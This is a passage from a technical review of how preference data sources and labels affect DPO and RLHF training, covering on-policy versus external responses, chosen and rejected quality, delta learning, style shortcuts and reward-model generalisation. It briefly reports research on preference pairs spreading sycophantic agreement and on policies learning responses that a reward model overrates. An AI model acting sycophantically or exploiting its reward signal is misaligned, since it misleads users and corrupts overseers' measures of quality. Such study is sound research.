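The two results differ in what they assume about the model. Pan and colleagues' theorem treats each response separately, so comparisons between other responses provide no information about an absent one. Song and colleagues assume that responses share features and that the true reward is a linear function of them. If either assumption fails, the shared weights can promote a bad response as easily as a good one. Suppose the second feature is length and annotators prefer a paragraph to a single sentence. The linear model would then rate a ten-page answer higher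 still, even if annotators would find it too long.

A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so the probabilities of responses absent from the data will almost certainly change during training. Whether they rise or fall depends on what the network has learnt to treat as similar, which can't be determined from the measurements available before training. Pan and colleagues recommend making sure that the pairs include enough high-reward responses, so that training has direct evidence about them and doesn't rely on a guess about generalisation. In the A/B/C example, that would mean collecting comparisons with C before deciding how often the policy should give it.

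## Choosing the source of the training responses

Comparisons with C have to come from a source that produces C, such as the reference model, which gives C in 9 per cent of its samples. It gives B in only 1 per cent, so pairs that include B would be much harder to get from it. The chance of drawing B at least once is 2 per cent with two samples per prompt, 8 per cent with eight, and still only 47 per cent with 64. A stronger model that usually answers with B would usually supply it in a single sample.

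Responses sampled from the reference model start with little or no mismatch, and they contain the mistakes that the policy makes in use. However, they are rarely much better than the model's usual answers, and the developer has to generate and label a new set whenever the reference model changes. Stronger models supply good responses that the reference model seldom gives, but the mismatch is larger and using them is often expensive. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3, an open post-training project from 2024, cost about $10,000. Weaker models are cheap to run and provide plenty of examples of what to avoid. People can write about matters that no model handles well, but they write slowly.

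### Own samples and external responses compared

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, compared training on a model's own responses with training on external ones. Of the three models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The external data were about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For the other dataset, the researchers sampled two responses from the model itself for each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both datasets, so any difference in results could not be due to different annotators.

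The researchers trained each model with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either external data or the model's own samples, and they tested all four sequences. The model produced by the first round became the reference model for the second and generated any own samples used there, so each round was a separate offline run. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one written by GPT-4, and a statistical correction reduces the judge's bias towards long answers.

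| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| External | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| External, then external | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| External, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then external | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama did better with its own samples than with external data at every point. Phi-2 always did better with external data, although neither source helped much. For Zephyr, the better source changed after the first round. External data added 12.7 points in that round, compared with 5.6 for its own samples. After a round on external data, Zephyr's own samples added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more external data.

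The size of the initial mismatch does not seem to explain the pattern. Sun and colleagues found that Llama gave its own response a higher probability than an external response to the same prompt 91 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for Zephyr and 87 per cent for Phi-2. The mismatch was therefore about the same for all three starting models by this measure, yet using a model's own samples tripled the gain for Llama and more than halved it for Zephyr. The measure ignores how much more probable one response is than the other, so it could miss a real difference. The researchers conclude that distribution shift is not the only factor and perhaps not the main one.

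### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues propose instead that preference training has two stages. In the first, called preference injection, the model rarely produces responses that the labeller likes and benefits most from diverse pairs. In the second, called preference fine-tuning, the model already produces reasonable responses and benefits most from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama started in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and a round of training on external data moved Zephyr from the first to the second.

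To separate the effects of response diversity and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both responses in each pair therefore came from a single model other than Zephyr. After a first round on these pairs, Zephyr scored 13.5, about the same as with its own samples and well below the 20.8 it reached with UltraFeedback. When the first round used UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama pairs brought the score to 29.3, compared with 33.3 for Zephyr's own samples and 23.8 for more UltraFeedback. A GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama responses to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 59 per cent of the time, so response quality alone cannot explain why the Llama pairs helped so little in the first round.

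Diversity is one possible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper measures diversity as the average difference in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response, which depends partly on their lengths and does not capture variety across the dataset. Contrast within pairs would also explain the result. Each UltraFeedback pair contains the response that GPT-4 rated best of four from different models, and one of the other three. Two samples from Llama are likely to resemble each other, so a pair of them shows which Llama response is better but does not compare either with the kind of answer Zephyr gives. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters before training, 1,278 after training on its own samples and 1,903 after training on UltraFeedback. Part of what it learnt from UltraFeedback may have been to write fuller answers.

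The paper also offers a test of which stage a model has reached. The derivation defines an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, whose log-probabilities act as the rewards in a Bradley–Terry model of the labeller's preferences. The better source is the one whose probabilities more often rank responses in the same order as $\pi_G$. Since a model nearly always gives its own responses the higher probability, its agreement with $\pi_G$ is roughly the share of comparisons in which the labeller prefers the model's response to the external one.

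In practice, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the model and takes the two external responses to the same prompt. The preference model then judges the four possible match-ups. If the model's own responses win more than half of them, the next round should use own samples, and otherwise external data. Sun and colleagues ran this on 2,000 prompts and estimate the cost at about 3 per cent of one training epoch. (One caption in the paper defines the score as the share won by the external responses, but the printed scores fit only the opposite definition.)

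At the start, Llama scored 0.62, Zephyr 0.40 and Phi-2 0.23. After a round on external data, Zephyr scored 0.66. The researchers later added Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, for fifteen decisions in all, and the test picked the better source in fourteen. In four of those fourteen, the two sources ended within 0.6 points of each other, which is within sampling error for 805 prompts. If those four are excluded, the test was right in ten of eleven decisions.

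The test's one miss was for Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. The score of 0.58 favoured own samples, but Zephyr's win rate reached 22.2 with external data and only 19.2 with own samples. Under AlpacaEval's judge with its length correction, own samples won only 46 per cent of comparisons with external ones, so the two judges favoured different sources. The test also failed in one of nine cases with SLiC-HF, another offline method. It favoured own samples for Llama after a round on external data, and the win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7.

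The results support the test more than the theory of stages. A developer who trained on whichever responses the labeller preferred would make the same decisions as one who used the test, and those decisions would be equally good if there were no stages and models learnt more from better responses. The evidence that a single model changes stage comes only from Zephyr. The one result that a rule based on quality fails to predict is the weak first round with Llama pairs, and contrast within pairs can explain it.

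### Quality of the chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised checkpoint from the Tülu 3 project. For each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from various models and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort them into quality tiers. The table gives the average reward scores and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates after training. The win rate before training was 12.7%.

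| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Chosen score | Rejected score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best raised their reward score by 4.0 and the win rate by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected responses from high to worst lowered their reward score by 5.3 and raised the win rate by 2.9 points. Per unit of reward, changing the chosen responses affected the win rate about five times as much as changing the rejected ones.

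Better chosen responses also widen the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the first four rows do not isolate the effect of the chosen responses' quality. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets with matched gaps. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0. With a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the win rate from 21.3 to 28.4. When they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones, the win rate rose by only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

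Scores on other benchmarks changed less than those on AlpacaEval 2. Going from low to best chosen responses raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 79.3 to 80.4, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 61.4 to 64.8. The reward model and AlpacaEval's judge may also share some preferences, which would exaggerate the effect on the win rate.

Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, to which they added responses from Mistral models. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing human-written responses. The best result on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.9, and the models trained on every combination of tiers scored below the starting model on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. But this experiment used only 4,603 prompts, about a ninth as many as in the UltraFeedback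 experiment, so we can't separate the effect of human authorship from that of dataset size.

Adding some of the starting model's own samples to external data helped, especially when the external data were already good. Following a procedure from Tülu 3, Pan and colleagues took 10 per cent of the prompts, drew eight responses to each from the starting model and put the highest-scoring one into the pair. The win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses came from the best tier, and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. The gain on poor data may be smaller, because the chosen score listed for those data belongs to the medium tier, which reached 26.7 without the model's samples. Using 20 per cent gave no further gain. The paper describes the mixed and unmixed datasets as having the same chosen responses, so the model's samples seem to have served mainly as rejected responses. Pan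 and colleagues stopped at 20 per cent because earlier work, including the Tülu 3 report, had linked heavy use of a model's own samples to unstable training.

### When DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also analyse the case where the chosen responses are fixed, for instance because a stronger model wrote them, while the rejected responses are sampled from the current policy. They show that DPO then behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

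Each DPO step follows the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ minus that of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, with the weight $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$ on each pair. If $\beta$ is small, the implicit rewards stay close to zero and the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is close to one half for every pair. The two gradient terms can then be averaged separately. For rejected responses sampled from the policy itself, the average is zero:

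$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Take a policy that gives one response 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. A small increase in the score of the rarer response raises its log-probability at a rate of 0.9 and lowers that of the common one at a rate of 0.1. Weighted by how often the policy samples each, these effects cancel: $0.1\times0.9-0.9\times0.1=0$. Keeping the next term in the expansion of $\sigma$, and ignoring a small change to the weight on the chosen responses, leaves

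$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The first term in the bracket is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, and the second is a weak KL penalty. In an experiment that used the best UltraFeedback responses as the chosen ones, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8. Their scores were within a point of each other on the other four benchmarks.

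The approximation becomes less accurate as the implicit rewards move apart. At $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 20 nats in the log-ratios, which can easily occur with long responses, reduces this factor from 0.5 to 0.12. The result also depends on where the rejected responses come from. If the developer sampled them from the reference model before training, their average gradient is zero only at the first step. After that, it pushes the policy away from the reference model's responses. If a third model wrote them, the average is generally not zero even at the start, and the rejected responses help determine what the policy learns.

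### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng and colleagues studied pairs in which other models wrote both responses. According to their delta learning hypothesis, a pair can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already produces, as long as one is better than the other. In a first test, they kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in this set lowered Llama's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0.

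A second experiment counted the bold section headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 on average, and fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised the average to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it. The policy learnt the direction of the difference and went far beyond both examples, which is useful if the difference reflects quality but harmful otherwise.

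The gradient explains why the weakness of the responses need not matter. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the update is proportional to the average gradient for the chosen responses minus the average for the rejected ones. Errors that both sources make equally often cancel, whereas supervised fine-tuning would teach them to the policy. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where the strength of a model is the cosine $\alpha$ between its parameters and the ideal ones. A student of strength $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, of strength $\alpha_c$, to those of a weaker one, of strength $\alpha_r$. It improves with high probability, given enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, if

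$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. For teachers with strengths 0.6 and 0.4 and a student of 0.8, the left side is 0.072, so $s$ has to be below 0.09. In high dimensions, randomly chosen errors are almost unrelated and $s$ is close to zero. Language models trained on similar text may share many errors, so the condition is less certain for them.

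For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the checkpoint that Pan and colleagues used. In the original 2024 Tülu 3 recipe, models of up to 72 billion parameters answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. Geng and colleagues instead took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without a judge. Generating the responses took about 6 per cent as much computation as in the original recipe. Training on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. A GPT-4o judge preferred the larger model's response in 80.5 per cent of pairs, and training on the judge's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

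The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as the starting model's own. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. In both, the rejected responses were much better than the starting model's, and Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good behaviour.

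*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, describes preference data that combine delta learning pairs with pairs labelled by a GPT judge. The two kinds of pair improved different tasks. The developers found that both needed a strong contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, and that training beyond an optimal amount reduced performance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Olmo 3 therefore adopted delta learning's contrast and labelling rule, but it did not test whether weak chosen responses suffice, because Qwen3-32B is much larger than the model being trained.

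*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how other developers reused these pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. DPO at first left the model less accurate than the supervised checkpoint, although the same recipe had not done so with an ordinary dense model. DPO improved the model once the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work across the subnetworks. A poor result may therefore come from the training set-up even if the data are sound.

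### Differences in style that predict the label

A fixed pair of models differs in style as well as in quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how much this can matter. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that looks only at this feature then identifies the chosen response with accuracy

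$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, bullet points alone predict 75 per cent of the labels. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the models still use bullet points at the same rates. When many models contribute, answers from the model that uses bullet points most are preferred in some comparisons and rejected in others, so bullet points predict the label less well.

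Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset with responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, and made new versions in which a single pair of models generated all the responses. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks with the original data and lost 0.14 points with the single pairs. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved on average with the original data. When trained to prefer Qwen3-4B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, three of the six got worse and the others stayed the same or gained much less. Using more models to generate responses, without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

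These results do not refute Geng and colleagues, who trained different checkpoints on different pairs and obtained gains with both Qwen and Llama responses. Style may not be the whole explanation either, because several of Curci and colleagues' pairs resemble those that did harm in Geng and colleagues' study. They came from models far stronger than a 1-billion-parameter starting model, such as a 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 7-billion one. But Curci and colleagues' results show that having a larger model write the chosen responses and a smaller one the rejected responses does not guarantee an improvement.

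*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs with neutral content can also spread an unwanted tendency to agree with the user. Its experiments include the pairing from Olmo 3.

### Whether quality or difference matters more

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on DPO's performance. Geng and colleagues' results with weak pairs contradict the strict form of this claim. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, yet a policy trained with its responses as the chosen ones reached 36.1. Pan and colleagues obtained a similar score, 36.5, from the same checkpoint with their best responses, although the two evaluations used somewhat different settings. The ceiling does apply when the rejected responses come from the current policy, because DPO then behaves like supervised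 fine-tuning.

The quality of the chosen response also matters, not only its difference from the rejected one. With the gap held at about 3.5, Pan and colleagues still found a difference of 8.7 points between good and poor chosen responses. Pairs with the same gap can teach a model different things. A pair that contrasts a confused answer with a mediocre one teaches little to a model that never gives confused answers, whereas a pair that contrasts a decent answer with an excellent one may teach it what it lacks.

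Both studies found that once the rejected responses are clearly worse than the chosen ones, making them even worse brings little benefit. They disagree about improving chosen responses that are already better than the starting model's own. Geng and colleagues found almost no further benefit, while Pan and colleagues found a large one. This may be because the lower tiers of chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' study were worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT writes by itself, in which case both sets of results would lead us to expect a gain from improving them. Scoring the checkpoint's own responses with the same reward model would settle this. The choice of benchmark may also explain the difference, since AlpacaEval 2 scores depend strongly on the quality of the chosen responses, but AlpacaEval 2 has little weight in an average over eleven benchmarks.

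### Matching the source to the starting model

The comparison that Sun and colleagues propose is a practical first step whether or not the stages they describe exist, because it needs only a few thousand samples to show which of the available responses the labeller prefers. The table combines its result with the other evidence. Most of the experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the recommendations are less certain for larger models.

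| Starting model | Source to try first | Evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own responses beat the external ones, as with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own samples | 34.0 against 27.7 in Sun and colleagues | The result depends on the judge |
| Its own responses lose, but it learns readily, as with Zephyr-7B | External pairs from several models, then own samples | 20.8 against 13.7 in the first round, and 33.3 after the second | Only one model showed the switch |
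| Its own responses lose badly, as with Phi-2 | External pairs | 6.0 against 4.2 | Neither source brought much improvement |
| A capable supervised checkpoint with good external pairs available | Those pairs, with own samples for about a tenth of the prompts | 39.4 against 34.5 in Pan and colleagues | Poor external data gained much less |
| A capable supervised checkpoint without a stronger model or a judge | Pairs from smaller models, with the chosen responses near its own level | 57.2 to 63.4 in Geng and colleagues | Single pairs of models failed in Curci and colleagues, so several are safer |
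| Any model for which only human-written responses exist | Those responses, after a small trial | 12.7 to 20.9 with Open Assistant 2 | The data also contained model responses |

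## Checking that the preference labels hold for these responses

Most of the experiments on data sources relied on automatic judges, which can disagree, as they did about Zephyr's responses. Labels in the training pairs can also be unreliable, because a judge that ranks one model's responses accurately may misrank another's. Even with correct labels, training can go wrong if the winning responses share a style or the dataset rarely compares the best responses with each other.

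### Reward models outside their training data

A reward model learns from responses that particular models or people wrote. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, limit how wrong it can be on responses from elsewhere. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square error there. On another distribution $D$, its average error satisfies

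$$\big|\mathbb E_{D}[\hat r-r^*]\big|\le\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}.$$

For a single prompt, the quantity under the square root is the earlier coverage coefficient $C^*$, with $D$ as the target policy. The proof rewrites the average error under $D$ as a weighted average under $D_{\text{train}}$ and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Tang and colleagues take $D$ to be the policy's responses during RLHF, but the argument also holds for a batch of responses that a developer wants to label.

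A reward model with a training error of 0.05 can have an error of up to 0.5 on a batch containing only response B from the A/B/C example if it was trained on responses sampled from the reference model. If it was trained on equal numbers of A and B, its error on that batch can reach only about 0.07.

A change of prompts adds another factor. If mathematics makes up 10 per cent of the reward model's training prompts and 40 per cent of the new ones, the factor is $\sqrt{0.4^2/0.1+0.6^2/0.9}\approx1.4$. A developer still needs experiments to get a usable number for real text, because nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ from pairwise labels or compute the coefficient this analysis requires.

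In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour the language models they were built from. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight models and had three groups of reward models, based on Tülu, Llama and Qwen, rank them. Each group ranked the responses of its own base model, or of that model's family, higher than the other groups did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data, which includes Tülu's own responses, also favoured Tülu more than those trained on another dataset did.

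A judge's bias towards responses from its own model family largely cancels when one model wrote both responses in a pair, but it can change the label when two models wrote them. If the reference model wrote one response and a stronger external model wrote the other, a judge from either model's family will tend to favour that model's response.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and the version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. PPO reached about the same level as DPO when the reward model shared the starting model's lineage and was trained on similar prompts, whether it scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Results fell significantly when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 Instruct or was trained on different prompts. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 share the same pre-trained model, so a difference in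 later training was enough to cause the drop.

PPO is a harsher test than offline labelling, because the policy can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. In a second experiment, which is closer to labelling a fixed dataset, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. A high-scoring judge from another family is therefore a reasonable first choice for labelling one model's responses. The experiment does not test how well such a judge compares responses from different models.

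Average scores can also hide weaknesses. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the best one using Tülu's preference data scored 74.3 on factual accuracy and 71.3 on recognising off-topic answers. The best one using the Skywork preference data scored 62.9 on factual accuracy and 93.7 on recognising off-topic answers. A developer whose prompts are mostly factual questions should prefer the first, although the second has the higher average. Earlier benchmarks could be even more misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench was correlated with worse results after RLHF.

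Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly. An offline label records only which score was higher, so the size of the gap does not affect DPO directly. However, when the gap is smaller, a smaller error can reverse the label. Some pairs have no correct label. For example, Malik and colleagues' benchmark includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a preference for "red" over "green" is arbitrary.

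### When the source predicts the label

Suppose a stronger model wrote one response in every pair, the reference model wrote the other, and the stronger model's response won 90 per cent of the time. A policy that recognises the stronger model's style, and nothing else, can reduce the average DPO loss from 0.693 to

$$-0.9\log0.9-0.1\log0.1\approx0.325.$$

The loss would fall by more than half without the policy learning what makes one of the stronger model's answers better than another. Held-out pairs from the same two sources would not reveal this, because style predicts their labels just as well.

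Pairs in which one model wrote both responses weaken this shortcut, because the source doesn't help predict their labels. If they make up half the dataset, the source predicts 70 per cent of the labels overall. The lowest average loss the policy can reach using the source alone rises to about 0.51, and it has to learn some other difference between the responses to reduce the loss further.

A developer can look for the shortcut by training a small classifier to predict the labels from surface features such as length, headings, lists and common opening phrases. If it predicts most of the labels correctly on held-out prompts, a policy could learn to rely on the same features. The labels may still be right, since a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. A more direct check is to rewrite a sample of responses in one format, without changing their content, and have the judge compare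 them again. Frequent reversals would mean that the original labels depended on presentation.

*RM-Bench* (2024) is an existing benchmark that tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors regardless of the response's style. Reward models that scored higher on it also selected better answers from those a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model gave to coding and mathematics problems.

Razin and colleagues' experiment with fixed wordings shows how completely a preference-trained model can depend on surface features. Each prompt asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen response was always one of four expressions of agreement, and the rejected response was always one of four expressions of disagreement. Starting from four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers trained both separate reward models and DPO's implicit rewards on these pairs. Both kinds ranked the original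 wordings perfectly, even for new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2 per cent correctly.

Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the implicit reward had learnt to score the wrong meaning higher whenever the wording changed. The experiment has the same structure, with a surface feature identifying every winner during training, although it did not use two models as sources.

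### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

A separate reward model calculates its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that partly encodes its meaning. The score is the inner product of this representation $h$ with a learnt vector. If training changes only that vector, a step on one pair changes the score of any other response $\bar y$ in proportion to

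$$\langle h_{\bar y},\,h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\rangle.$$

Suppose "Yes" is the chosen response and "No" the rejected one, with representations $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. If "Sure" has the representation $(0.8,0.6)$ and "Nope" has $(-0.8,0.6)$, training on the first pair changes their scores in proportion to $1.6$ and $-1.6$. The reward model has then learnt to score "Sure" above "Nope", although neither was in its training data.

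DPO's implicit reward depends on token probabilities instead. Suppose each response is a single token, and the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.1, "Sure" 0.25 and "Nope" 0.05. With fixed hidden representations, a training step on "Yes" and "No" changes only their logits, as in the softmax calculation for A, B and C. The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore fall by the same amount, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove this for all single-token responses absent from the training data, so the implicit reward ranks pairs of them no better than chance.

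The outcome can be worse than chance for longer responses. Razin and colleagues show that the effect of one token on another depends on whether the tokens are the same and whether their contexts are similar. If two different tokens are likely in similar contexts, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. A paraphrase consists largely of such alternatives, so rewarding one wording can reduce the implicit reward of another with the same meaning.

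Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of reward on ordinary datasets, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
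| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The largest effect is in the fifth row, where a model that ranked almost every solution correctly in one mathematics dataset did little better than guessing on another, while a separate reward model built from the same network remained accurate. But when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate. Razin and colleagues do not establish why, so the evidence does not support a blanket claim that implicit rewards generalise worse.

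Earlier work had found the implicit reward at a more consistent disadvantage. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on three preference datasets and tested them on others. The two performed about equally well on held-out data from the training source, but the separate reward model did better in over 90 per cent of tests on other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and by up to 7 per cent. It also did worse when the researchers kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from Llama-3-8B models, the kind of shift most relevant here.

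These results are evidence against using a DPO model's implicit reward to label further pairs. When Lin and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, the model scored 13.9 on AlpacaEval with labels from a separate reward model and 11.1 with labels from the implicit reward.

A DPO model can learn to rank responses without learning to generate good ones. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for the separate reward model, but the DPO model could not generate a single correct route. This result counts against a common explanation for the gap, which is that a DPO model has to learn to write good responses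 whereas a separate reward model only has to recognise them. It also means that high ranking accuracy is poor evidence that a policy will produce better responses.

### DPO as a weighted projection

DPO can also fail when every label is sound and the dataset is unlimited. Gopalan and colleagues trace this to a language model's limited number of parameters. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response, so that some policy matches every possible reward function. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards can match only some reward functions.

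Suppose the dataset compares two responses $n$ times, the first wins with true probability $p^*$, and the policy's implicit rewards predict a probability $p_\theta$. The expected loss on these comparisons is

$$n\big[-p^*\log p_\theta-(1-p^*)\log(1-p_\theta)\big]=n\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)+\text{a constant}.$$

Summing this over all pairs shows that DPO optimises for the policy whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by the number of times it was compared. Gopalan and colleagues call this a projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express. If the policy can express the true reward exactly, every term reaches its minimum and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the policy gets right.

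Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely, so coverage is as good as it can be. Raising the first response's probability relative to the third's lowers the second's relative to the third's by the same factor. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0.

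Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better by 1, so annotators prefer it 73 per cent of the time, as they should. DPO matches this preference by setting $\beta\theta$ close to 1. This raises the probability of the first response and necessarily lowers that of the second. The following table gives the result for different mixtures of comparisons at $\beta=1$.

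| Comparisons in the data | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| First against third only | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| 90% first against third, 5% for each other pair | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.296 | 1.87 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| First against second only | 0.186 | 0.507 | 0.307 | 2.20 |

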